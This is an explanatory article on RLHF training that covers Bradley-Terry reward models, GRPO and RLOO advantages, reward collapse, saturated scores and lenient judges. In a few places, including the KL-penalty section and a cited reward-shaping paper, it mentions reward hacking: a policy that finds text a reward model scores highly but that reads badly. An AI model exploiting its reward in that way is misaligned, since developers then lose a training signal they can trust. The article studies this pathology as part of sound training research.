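# Reward saturation and reward collapse in RLHF, and the degenerate sample groups they produce

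## How scores on a group of answers become a training update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a language model to people's preferences. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each answer a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Developers apply RLHF after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers.

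The method needs scores that differ, because a prompt whose answers all get the same score gives the model no reason to prefer one answer over another. If the scores differ only because of the scorer's own error, the model is trained on that error. A group of answers in either condition is called a degenerate group. The scorer can cause this by crowding good answers together near the top of its scale (saturation) or by having only a few values to give. It can also happen because the answers really are all correct or all incorrect.

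### From preferences to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a widely copied version of the procedure, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them with supervised learning. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on such comparisons. The reward model is a language model without its word-producing final layer, and it takes a prompt and a completion and outputs a single number.

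The training data for the reward model contain no such numbers, only orderings. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, supplies the link:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 point and an 88% chance if it is 2 points. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons, so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The gap between two scores is then the logarithm of the odds that a labeler prefers the first answer.

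The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 10 points to every answer for one prompt changes no probability, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. OpenAI set it by shifting the scores until the contractors' own answers averaged zero. Every comparison is between answers to the same prompt, so the data do not directly show whether an answer scoring 3.1 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 2.4 on another. The labels are also noisy, since the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

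### The policy gradient and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. REINFORCE, the simplest rule for updating it, samples a completion and computes which change to the model's parameters would make that completion more probable. It then moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the score, or in the opposite direction if the score is negative.

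Updates based on raw scores are noisy. If all scores lie between 7 and 9, every sampled completion gets a strong push upward, even the poor ones, and the useful difference between them emerges only after many samples. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of what a typical completion for this prompt would score, reduces this noise. It does not change the average update as long as the baseline does not depend on the completion it is applied to. The probabilities of all possible completions sum to 1, so pushing them all up by the same amount has no net effect.

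InstructGPT used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a value model, a second network trained alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, notes that the value model adds memory and compute because it is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward model scores only the finished text. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) questioned in *Back to Basics* whether RLHF needs PPO at all. In their experiments with Llama and Pythia models, plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3% in win rate. They argue that a pretrained policy already concentrates its probability on a few plausible continuations, so the large, destabilizing updates that PPO guards against are rare. Both papers replace the value model with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

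One more term belongs to the objective. A reward model is a stand-in for human preference, and a policy that pursues its score far enough will find text that scores well and reads badly. RLHF therefore keeps a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charges the policy for moving away from it. The charge is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, which is zero when the two are identical. In the form given by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, training maximises

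expected score − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

averaged over the training prompts, with β (they write λ) setting the strength of the penalty. For a single completion the penalty comes to β times the logarithm of how much more probable the completion is under the policy than under the reference model. With β at 0.05, a completion that has become ten times as probable loses about 0.115 points.

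Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial because the model's text loses coherence without it. Practice has since split. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source training tool, gives zero as the default β and describes leaving the penalty out as common. The studies behind that choice mostly concern reasoning problems, where the model has to move a long way from its starting point and the score comes from an answer check, which is harder to fool than a learned reward model.

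### Reward models, judges and checkers

The policy-gradient step does not depend on where the score comes from. Wolfe points out in *GRPO++*, an explainer on these algorithms, that RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is used for problems with checkable answers, differ mainly in how they assign rewards. Three kinds of scorer are in use.

A reward model is the learned network described above. Its output is a continuous number, and exact ties between different texts are rare.

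A judge is a general language model instructed to grade answers. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains models to write long research answers, each question has its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The judge gives an answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the weighted combination of these scores is the reward.

A pass/fail checker is ordinary software. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the usual cases. For some mathematics problems, the policy must put its final answer in a box so that a rule can compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler runs the code against test cases. In the same training process, DeepSeek used a reward model for questions whose answers no rule could check, such as creative writing.

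Such mixtures are now common. The reinforcement-learning stage of *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented family of models, used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with some answers scored by checkers and others by judges. A single run can therefore contain some groups whose scores are all ones and zeros and others whose scores are rubric averages, and the same formula handles both.

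### The group and its advantages

A group is the set of G completions that the policy samples for one prompt and the scorer scores together. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 completions per question, while groups of 8 or 16 are common elsewhere. The update uses each completion's advantage, which is its score relative to the rest of the group, instead of its raw score.

The most common way to compute it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced:

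advantage = (score − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The standard deviation measures the spread of scores within the group. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when all the scores are equal. DeepSeekMath's formula lacks ε and, taken literally, would give 0/0 for such a group. Later statements of the method include it, such as the one in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

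The alternative that Ahmadian and colleagues brought to RLHF is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). It compares each score with the mean of the others and stops there:

advantage = score − mean of the other G − 1 scores

Leaving a completion's own score out of its baseline keeps the baseline independent of that completion, as the argument above requires. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the result differs from subtracting the full group mean only by the constant factor G/(G − 1), which adjusting the learning rate can compensate for. The main difference between GRPO and RLOO is that GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's scores.

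If four completions score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their mean score is 0.5. The squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.224.

| Score | Score − mean | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 | −0.40 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 | −0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.34 | 0.40 |

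Both methods push the last completion up and the first one down, and push the middle two a third as hard. Wolfe points out that every token in a completion gets the same advantage. If the best answer is 500 tokens long, training reinforces all 500, including those in any weak sentence.

Some papers, including *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), which studies groups in which every answer is correct, divide by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation. The standard deviation in the example then becomes 0.258 and the outer advantages become ±1.16. The choice matters only when comparing logged values from two code bases, which may follow different conventions.

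If all four completions instead score 0.6, the mean is 0.6 and every distance from it is zero. GRPO computes 0/(0 + ε) for each completion, so all four advantages are zero. RLOO also gives four zeros, because it subtracts a mean of 0.6 from each score. Four scores of 0.1 or of 1.0 would give the same result, so the update does not reflect whether the answers were all excellent or all bad.

In RLOO, a group with identical scores can still produce nonzero advantages because, according to Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*, the KL penalty is subtracted from each score before the advantage is computed. Suppose that all four completions score 0.6, β is again 0.05, and the first completion has become ten times as probable as under the reference model, while the probabilities of the other three have not changed. The rewards are then 0.485, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and the advantages are −0.115 for the first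 completion and about 0.04 for each of the rest. These advantages only pull the policy back toward the reference model and do not reflect differences in quality. GRPO keeps the penalty in a separate term of the loss, so its advantages stay at zero and any pull toward the reference model comes from that term.

Dividing by the spread matters most when scores are close together. If the scores in the first example were 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56, RLOO's advantages would be ten times smaller, between −0.04 and 0.04. GRPO's would hardly change, because the spread would also be ten times smaller, and the best answer would still get about 1.34. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training language models to make recommendations, states the general rule that, with ε at zero, GRPO advantages stay the same when every score is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same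 positive number, as long as the scores are not all equal. Ignoring shifts suits a reward model whose zero point is arbitrary, but ignoring the size of the gaps is harder to justify, because under Bradley-Terry the gap between two scores determines how strongly one answer is preferred. A gap of 0.06 points means a nearly even preference of 51.5 to 48.5.

With a pass/fail checker, if k of the G answers are right, the standard deviation within the group is √(k(G − k))/G. In a group of eight with four right answers, that is 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. With one right answer it is 0.33, so the right answer gets +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject, lists this as one of GRPO's biases, since prompts with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers have a small standard deviation and therefore large advantages.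 Hugging Face's trainer can skip the division by the standard deviation or use the whole batch's standard deviation instead of the group's. Without any division, however, the size of the update depends on the raw scale of the scores.

Large advantages on single answers do not produce a large update, however. Bay and Yearick show that for pass/fail scores, the GRPO update from one prompt equals the within-group spread times a contrast. The contrast is the average direction that would make the right answers more probable, minus the same average for the wrong ones. The update is therefore 0.5 times the contrast for the evenly split group of eight, 0.33 times the contrast for the group with one success, and zero for a unanimous group.

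### What "collapse" refers to

Researchers use "collapse" for at least four different things. In reward collapse, in the strict sense, a reward model gives every prompt the same distribution of scores. In a uniform group, all the completions get the same score. In advantage collapse, a term from He and colleagues, the advantages vanish. In mode collapse, the policy writes nearly the same text every time. A uniform group always has zero advantages if they are computed from scores alone, but the other conditions don't always occur together. A reward model can repeat one wide distribution of scores on every prompt without producing a uniform group, and a group can be uniform without mode collapse, as when four quite different poems all score 0.6. A remedy for one condition may do nothing for another, so the following sections cover them separately.

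## When a reward model gives every prompt the same spread of scores

Different kinds of prompt call for different patterns of scores. An answer to "What is the capital city of New Zealand?" is right or wrong, so its score should be high or low, while stories about a best friend vary by degrees, and their scores should too. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, by Song, Cai and colleagues (2023 machine-learning workshop, revised October 2025), reports that a reward model trained on rankings for long enough gives every prompt the same distribution of scores. The paper calls this reward collapse.

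A later paper on training reasoning models to be brief, *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), uses the term in an unrelated sense. It applies the term to runs in which the policy's reasoning shrinks below a threshold, such as 500 tokens on one mathematics benchmark, while accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. This is a failure of the policy rather than the reward model failure that Song and colleagues describe.

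### Why the loss has one best list of scores

In their setting, a labeler ranks n answers to each prompt and the reward model gives every answer a score between 0 and 1. For each prompt, training maximises

the sum, over all pairs of answers, of U(score of the higher-ranked answer − score of the lower-ranked answer)

The utility U is increasing, so the sum grows as the model scores the better answer in each pair further above the worse one. U is also concave, so each increase in the gap adds less than an equal increase before it. Choosing U(z) = log σ(z), the log-sigmoid, gives the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section with its sign reversed.

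Suppose the network is large enough to give any training answer any score. Training can then optimize the scores for each prompt separately, and the problem is the same every time: find n numbers between 0 and 1 that make the sum as large as possible. The sum depends only on the answers' ranks, not on the prompt or the text of the answers, so the best answer about New Zealand gets the same score as the best story, the second-best answer gets the same score as the second-best story, and so on.

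Suppose a labeler ranks five answers to the New Zealand question, four saying Wellington and one saying Auckland. The labeler has to put the four correct answers in some order, perhaps by how well they read. With U(z) = log-sigmoid(4z), the best possible scores for five ranked answers are 1, 0.82, 0.50, 0.18 and 0. The lowest-ranked correct answer therefore scores 0.18, which is closer to the wrong answer's score than to any other correct answer's. A ranking contains only the order, so the step from fourth to fifth place looks the same as the step from first to second. If the labeler could declare ties and training skipped the tied pairs, only the four comparisons between a correct answer and the wrong one would remain, and the best scores would be 1 for every correct answer and 0 for Auckland.

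Real training stops before it reaches the optimum, and the paper's Theorem 1 allows for this. It assumes that U is strongly concave, meaning its curvature never falls below some positive constant m, and that the model has fitted the rankings almost completely. Each prompt's scores are then close to one common list plus an offset c(x) that may differ between prompts. The offset is the arbitrary zero point of a prompt's scores, and it drops out of the advantages.

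Strong concavity keeps a prompt's scores close to the shifted common list when the prompt's sum is close to its maximum. If the sum falls short of the maximum by δ, the squared distances between the scores and the list add up to at most 2δ/(mn), where m is the strong concavity constant. For log-sigmoid on a scale from 0 to 1, m is about 0.197. With five answers and a shortfall of 0.01, the root-mean-square distance is then at most about 0.06.

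A shortfall of 0.01 is very small, though. The lowest possible loss for five answers under log-sigmoid is 4.54, which the model reaches with scores of 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Evenly spaced scores of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 give a loss of 4.81, only 6% higher. A reward model can therefore be close to its minimum loss while its scores are still quite different from the collapsed ones.

### How the utility shapes the scores

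As the number of ranked answers grows, the list of scores that every prompt shares approaches a fixed distribution that depends only on the utility function U. Song and colleagues derive this distribution for several choices of U, and the results belong to the Beta family. Beta(a, a) is a symmetric distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. It is flat when a is 1, and as a falls further below 1, the scores concentrate more near 0 and 1.

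For U(z) = z^γ, with γ between 0 and 1, the limit is Beta((1−γ)/2, (1−γ)/2). For U(z) = log z it is Beta(1/2, 1/2), and for U(z) = −1/z it is the uniform distribution. The table shows these limits alongside the optimal scores for a ranking of only five answers.

| Utility | Best scores for five ranked answers | Distribution for very many answers |
|---|---|---|
| √z | 1, 0.93, 0.50, 0.07, 0 | Beta(1/4, 1/4) |
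| log z | 1, 0.83, 0.50, 0.17, 0 | Beta(1/2, 1/2) |
| −1/z | 1, 0.77, 0.50, 0.23, 0 | uniform |
| log-sigmoid(4z) | 1, 0.82, 0.50, 0.18, 0 | at least 3.5% of scores tied at each end |
| log-sigmoid(z) | 1, 1, 0.50, 0, 0 | at least 35% of scores tied at each end |

The differences come from how heavily each utility penalises small gaps. The utility −1/z penalises nearly equal scores very heavily, so the scores spread out evenly. The penalty under √z is mild, so moving a score near the top further from all those below it raises the total utility more than crowding its neighbours lowers it. In the limit, about 62% of scores lie within 0.1 of one end or the other under √z, compared with 41% under log z and 20% under −1/z.

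### Ties at the two ends

The first three utilities in the table have infinite slope at zero, so giving two tied answers slightly different scores always increases the total utility. Log-sigmoid has a finite slope there, which is why it produces exact ties.

Raising the score of the answer ranked k-th out of n widens its gap to each of the n − k answers below it and narrows its gap to each of the k − 1 answers above. Because U is concave and no gap exceeds 1, each widening gap increases the sum at a rate of at least U′(1), the slope of U at 1, and each narrowing gap decreases the sum at a rate of at most U′(0). If (n − k) · U′(1) is larger than (k − 1) · U′(0), raising the score always increases the sum, so the score rises until it reaches the ceiling at 1.

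For log-sigmoid, U′(0) is 0.5 and U′(1) is about 0.269. In a ranking of five, raising the second answer's score increases the objective at a rate of at least 3 × 0.269 = 0.81 through the three answers below it, and decreases it at a rate of at most 0.5 through the answer above it, so the second answer ends up tied with the first. In a ranking of nine, the longest that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, at least three answers tie at the top and, by symmetry, at least three tie at the bottom.

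Theorem 4 in the paper is the version of this for long rankings. The share of answers at each end is at least

U′(1) / (U′(0) + U′(1))

which is 0.269/0.769, or about 35%, for log-sigmoid(z). Two answers picked at random from the same ranking then have exactly the same score at least a quarter of the time. For log-sigmoid(4z) the slopes are 2 and 0.072, and the guaranteed share drops to 3.5%.

Log-sigmoid(4z) on a scale from 0 to 1 is equivalent to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on a scale from 0 to 4. On a scale from 0 to 10, the guaranteed share is below 0.01%. The ties therefore depend on confining the scores to a narrow range, but every prompt gets the same list of scores even when the range is wide.

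### What collapse does to a group of samples

Reward collapse concerns the comparison between prompts. Within a single prompt, the fitted scores are still far apart, so a collapsed reward model does not by itself produce uniform groups. The scores 1, 0.82, 0.50, 0.18 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.38, and the scores 1, 1, 0.50, 0 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.45. The maximum for any set of scores between 0 and 1 is 0.5.

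The ties at the ends of the distribution hardly change this. If the policy samples eight completions and their scores are independent draws from the collapsed distribution, with 35% of the probability at each end, all eight tie in about 0.05% of groups. Even if half of the probability were at each end, the figure would be only 0.8%. Groups with identical scores become common only if the policy's completions no longer represent the whole ranking, for instance because nearly all of them resemble the answers that tied at the top.

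Four correct answers that deserve the same score get different ones, and training acts on the difference, whereas a uniform group gives it no difference to act on. If the policy produced the five answers about New Zealand with the scores above, GRPO would give them advantages of 1.33, 0.85, 0, −0.85 and −1.33. It would lower the probability of the lowest-scoring correct answer about two-thirds as strongly as that of the wrong one. A policy trained for long on such differences may settle on one favoured phrasing, which is a step toward preference collapse.

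The harm from reward collapse also depends on the algorithm. RLOO keeps the size of the score gaps, so collapse removes information about which prompts have answers that differ more. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which discards most of that information anyway, so collapse affects it less.

The theorems describe the scores a reward model gives to the answers it was trained on, but the policy writes new answers. The theorems do not establish how a reward model that has memorised its rankings will generalise to that unfamiliar text.

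### Two experiments

Song and colleagues first looked for the effect in real rankings. They trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters, as a reward model for ten passes over 128 prompts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, each with five ranked answers. Different prompts ended up with matching score distributions. These training conditions suit the theory very well because the network had about a million parameters for each of the 1,280 pairwise comparisons it had to fit.

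The second experiment used 8,192 synthetic questions and a smaller network, DeBERTa V3, and treated the length of an answer as its true reward. Length is a crude measure of quality, but unlike human rankings, it provides the correct distribution of scores for every question. For some questions the answer lengths were spread out, and for others they clustered around one short length and one long length. A reward model that learned the true reward would reproduce both patterns. With a single fixed utility, however, the trained model gave both kinds of question similar distributions of scores.

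This is good evidence that the mechanism operates when its assumptions hold, even though the second dataset is far larger than the first. It is weaker evidence about ordinary preference data, because rankings by length contain no mistakes, while human rankings contain disagreements that affect the result.

### Choosing the utility by prompt

Song and colleagues attribute the identical score distributions to using the same U for every prompt, so they propose training with a different U for each type of prompt, which they call a prompt-aware utility. Open-ended prompts get −1/z, which spreads the scores evenly, and closed-ended prompts get a nearly linear utility, which pushes the scores to the two ends of the range. The paper proves that the optimal distribution then depends on the prompt even when the network fits the rankings completely, and in its experiments the method substantially reduced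 collapse.

Somebody has to decide which prompts are open-ended. In the synthetic data, the experimenters assigned the type. For real prompts, labelers could mark it while ranking the answers, or a language model could classify each prompt beforehand. Many requests fall between the two types. For example, an explanation of photosynthesis for a child can contain plain errors and can also be better or worse written. The exponent in z^γ can be varied continuously to handle such cases, but somebody still has to choose its value.

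A harder problem is that the utility controls the shape of the score distribution but not the cutoff between correct and incorrect answers. With U(z) = z, an answer's score rises if more answers rank below it than above it and falls otherwise, so the top half of any ranking goes to 1 and the bottom half to 0, however many answers are correct. In the New Zealand example, the fourth correct answer would get 0, the same score as Auckland, even though the scores look like those of a right-or-wrong question.

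Labels that record how strongly a person prefers one answer would supply the missing information for each pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the version Meta used for Llama 2, which subtracts a margin m from the score gap inside the Bradley-Terry formula. If a labeler rated one answer 5 and the other 2, the margin is 3, and the model's score gap must be 3 points larger to reach the same loss as without the margin. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank at larger scale.

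Numerical ratings are hard to keep consistent. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead uses labels for which of two preferences is stronger, and requires the stronger preference's margin to be at least as large as the weaker one's. When the two preferences come from different prompts, the label indicates which prompt has the larger gap between responses, information that rankings within a single prompt can't provide.

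### How far the result reaches ordinary reward models

Most reward models, unlike the ones in the theorems, train on pairs of responses, give scores with no upper or lower limit, and pass over the training data once or twice.

Training on one pair of responses per prompt also gives every prompt the same spread of scores. If scores are between 0 and 1, the best solution always gives the winner 1 and the loser 0, so a slight preference between two good poems produces the same gap as a preference for a true statement over a false one. The Plackett-Luce loss, which some developers use to fit a whole ranking at once, has the same weakness because it too depends only on the scores and their order.

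Removing the limits on the scores removes the ties at the ends, but it adds no information about the prompt. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how unbounded scores can go wrong, using three options with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The first option wins roughly 73% of the thousand comparisons, so the fitted gap is close to its true value of 1. The single comparison has only one winner, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the best fit is an infinite gap. With probability 0.27 the third option wins that comparison, and a policy that maximizes the score without a KL penalty will then choose it although its true score is 0.

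Their example also suggests that repeated judgments can limit reward collapse, because disagreement between labelers is information about the prompt. If ten people compare two answers and split nine to one, the best-fitting reward gap is 2.2 points, while a seven-to-three split gives 0.85. A dataset with repeated judgments would therefore teach even a network with unlimited capacity that some choices are clearer than others. With only one judgment per pair, the network would have to learn this from similar prompts.

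For this reason, the number of training passes matters more than the other two departures. During the first pass, the model can score a comparison only by using what it has learned from other data. False statements lose to true ones on many prompts, so the model should learn to score them far apart. The order of four equally correct answers follows no pattern that carries over between prompts, so the gaps between their scores should stay small. The spread of scores can therefore differ between prompts while the model relies on patterns that carry over, but these differences disappear as it memorises individual rankings.

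*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training the reward model for only one pass over the data as the most common practice, because more passes risk overfitting. Zhu and colleagues note that a reward model's loss on unseen comparisons can get worse after the first pass. Their method counters this by replacing the labels, after each pass, with a blend of the old label and the model's current prediction. Rare comparisons then lose their influence before the gap between the two responses' scores can grow very large. The method should also slow reward collapse, because overfitting and collapse both depend on the model fitting every label completely.

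The one-pass rule has loosened somewhat. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many models under controlled conditions for *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, and eight of their eighteen best had passed over the data twice. Two passes over a large dataset is still much less repetition than ten passes over 128 prompts.

The same benchmark provides indirect evidence about collapse through 102 "Ties" questions, which have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between the two sets is larger than the spread among the correct answers. A model that gave every set of answers the same spread of scores would often fail the second requirement. The best model that Malik and colleagues trained, a 70-billion-parameter network fitted to pairs with the plain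 Bradley-Terry loss, scored 88.3 out of 100. The leading models on the benchmark scored from about 67 to 91.

These results make severe collapse on new prompts unlikely for the stronger models, though the lower scores are consistent with a milder form. They don't rule out collapse on the training prompts, which the test does not cover, and they include no open-ended questions. A direct test would track the score distributions of open-ended and closed-ended prompts, both seen and unseen, through each pass over a full-size preference dataset. Nobody appears to have published one, so the case for reward collapse in ordinary practice still rests on the theorems and on experiments designed to fit the rankings closely.

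## Scores crowded at the top of the scale

A scorer is saturated over a range of quality if replacing a worse answer in that range with a better one barely changes the score. The range is usually at the top of the scale, because training moves the policy's answers upward. Saturation pushes the scores of answers to the same prompt together, whereas reward collapse leaves them far apart.

Nobody can observe answer quality directly during training, so saturation needs a substitute definition. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train one model to write both answers and the rubrics for grading them. They count a group as saturated if its mean score is above a set level and its within-group spread is at most 0.06. Eight correct and equally clear answers to "What is 7 × 8?" would also meet this definition, even though the scorer is working correctly.

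Scores can crowd together because the scale has an upper limit, because the policy has improved past what the scorer can distinguish, or because the judge is lenient. A single run can have more than one of these causes.

### A bounded output

Some scorers bound a raw score with a sigmoid, which is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. Raw scores of −1 and 1 become 0.269 and 0.731, a gap of 0.462. Raw scores of 4 and 6 are also two points apart, but they become 0.982 and 0.998, a gap about 30 times smaller.

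With RLOO, the advantages shrink along with the gaps between scores. GRPO restores their size but not their proportions. Raw scores of 4, 5 and 6 would give GRPO advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, but applying the sigmoid first changes them to −1.36, 0.36 and 1.00. The middle answer is now reinforced because the sigmoid has moved its score closer to the best answer's than to the worst's. This kind of saturation is easy to repair if the raw scores are available, since they still differ.

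Scores can crowd just as closely at the top of scales that don't use a sigmoid. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train a model to answer questions about images, and some of their rule-based checks measure how many character edits separate an answer from the correct text. Answers with one mistake and answers with ten can both score above 0.9. Therefore, when all of a group's scores on a criterion are above a threshold, their method stretches them so that the lowest becomes 0.5, the highest becomes 1, and the rest keep their relative positions in between.

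For a reward with only one criterion, this stretching has no effect under GRPO, because shifting or rescaling all the rewards in a group doesn't change their advantages. It matters when a reward combines several criteria, because a criterion whose scores vary by 0.05 would otherwise have little influence next to one whose scores vary by 0.5. However, an answer gets no reward if it has only partial credit on two essential criteria, and after stretching, even a score of 0.95 on each is treated as partial credit if other answers in the group scored slightly higher on each.

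### A policy that outgrows its scorer

A rubric for essays on the French Revolution might give points for covering the fiscal crisis, the Estates-General and the Terror. The rubric gives a useful range of scores as long as some essays leave out one of these topics. Once the policy covers all three every time, every essay gets full marks, however well or badly it is argued.

Chen and colleagues examined 32,653 groups of eight answers sampled during training. In 24.5% of the groups, all eight answers received the same score. That score was at least 0.8 in 95.5% of these uniform groups and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%.

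Chen and colleagues attribute this to the improving policy, but the timing only partly supports that explanation. The average spread fell from 0.073 around step 50 to 0.064 around step 700, while the share of uniform groups barely changed, going from 24.2% to 22.4%. Their method revises the rubrics when saturation persists, so a steady share may mean that the rubrics kept pace with the policy. It may also mean that the rubrics were too easy from the start, or that the judge, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, scored answers too high. In a comparison run that updated its rubrics on a fixed schedule, the share of uniform groups stayed between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000. A policy outgrowing its rubrics would explain the rise, but it appears at only one checkpoint, with 100 prompts.

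The remedy is to switch training from the policy to the rubric writer when a moving average of the share of saturated groups reaches a threshold, initially 40%. The rubric writer trains on pairs of answers that the old rubric barely separated, and a new rubric earns a higher reward the further apart it scores the two answers while keeping their old order. If the old scores were tied, that order is arbitrary, and the rubric writer learns to favour one answer for no reason. Near-ties made up about 5% of the pairs in the paper's diagnostics, so this probably did limited damage.

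### A lenient judge

A judge can also give full marks to answers with visible faults, and how often it does so depends partly on whether it grades answers one at a time or together. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, tested both methods with two language models. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the maximum score to between 28% and 64% of translations, depending on the dataset, when it graded each one on its own, and to between 22% and 40% when it graded the candidates together. For DeepSeek-R1, the range fell from 19–47% to 3–13%. Grading the candidates side by side made their differences more noticeable. In GRPO training, rewards from a model that graded translations singly came close to the maximum early on, while rewards from joint grading rose more gradually.

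Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, report a more extreme case. They train a planner, a model that writes out the reasoning for a programming or mathematics problem. A second model, which stays fixed and is called the executor, reads this reasoning and produces the program or answer, and a checker tests the result. The planner's reward is

½ · (1 if the result passes, otherwise 0) + ½ · quality · uplift

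Uplift is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, each estimated from three attempts. Quality is a score from 0 to 1, normally from a reward model trained to score it.

In one experiment on programming problems, Han and colleagues replaced this reward model with a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which graded the reasoning against the same rubric. The judge gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged samples (95.5%), and the mean score was 0.990. The other 27 must have averaged about 0.78. If those 27 were scattered at random over groups of eight, about 69% of the groups would contain only perfect scores.

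A short lemma in the paper gives the consequence. Let q be the executor's chance of success with a particular piece of reasoning and q₀ its chance without any. If the judge gives every piece of reasoning in the group the same quality score c, the expected reward is

½q + ½c(q − q₀) = ½(1 + c)q − ½c·q₀

The last term is the same for the whole group, and ½(1 + c) is a positive constant, so the expected reward ranks the reasoning exactly as the success rate alone would. The judge uses compute without changing that ranking. GRPO cancels both the shift and the constant factor.

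The benchmark results fit this prediction. Averaged over four programming benchmarks, the planner and executor solved 54.9% of problems after training with the reward model, 51.5% after training with the judge and 52.3% after training with the checker alone.

The reward model learned from 6,000 groups, each containing a sound piece of reasoning about one problem and several versions in which a language model had inserted an error, such as a wrong operation or a missing edge case. Since the versions shared a problem and much of their wording, the reward model had to respond to the error itself. On 299 mathematics groups held back from training, it scored the sound version above the flawed one in 99.15% of pairs, with average scores of 0.933 for sound versions and 0.273 for flawed ones.

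That test uses the same kinds of planted errors as the training data. Han and colleagues do not report how widely the reward model's scores spread on the planner's own reasoning, so there is no figure to compare with the judge's 95.5%. The higher benchmark results are indirect evidence that the reward model's scores spread more widely than the judge's. The judge's failure may also be limited to small models that grade reasoning without knowing the right answer. The model that annotated the training data was given the final answer, and it gave flawed mathematical reasoning average scores of only 0.23 to 0.37, depending on the type of error.

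### Reward models without a ceiling

An ordinary reward model has no upper limit on its scores. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a linear layer converts the network's final hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and the answer, into a single score. A linear layer has the same slope everywhere, so it does not compress high scores.

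Saturation of the loss used to train the reward model is a separate matter. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the strength of the correction from one pair is 1 − σ(margin), where the margin is the gap between the two scores. It is 0.5 when the margin is 0 and 0.0067 when the margin is 5, so a pair that the model already separates by five points has almost no further effect on its training. The policy still learns from raw scores that are five points apart, because the sigmoid is used only in the loss and not when the trained model scores an answer.

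If an ordinary reward model gives all of a policy's answers nearly the same score, it must be because of what the network has learned. The linear layer computes a weighted sum of the hidden state, so two answers get the same score if their hidden states differ only in ways that cancel out or carry no weight. For example, if most of the preference data pair a fluent answer with a garbled one, the model can fit those pairs by learning to detect garbling, which does not help it rank eight fluent answers from one policy.

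A benchmark may not reveal that a reward model gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues point out that benchmark answers can differ substantially from the policy's own, which are the only ones a reward model scores during RLHF. Two other results show that benchmark accuracy is only loosely connected to training success. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, an ordinary reward model, Skywork-RM-V2, averaged 86.4 on RewardBench 2, while their own rubric-based scorer averaged only 49.2. Yet the policy trained with Skywork ended 9.5 points lower on average than the one trained with the rubric-based scorer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained policies with 13 reward models and compared each model's ranking accuracy with the true improvement it produced. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, even for accuracy measures that account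 for how harmful a ranking error is. Nearly equal scores could explain such results, but so could widely spread scores that put the policy's answers in the wrong order.

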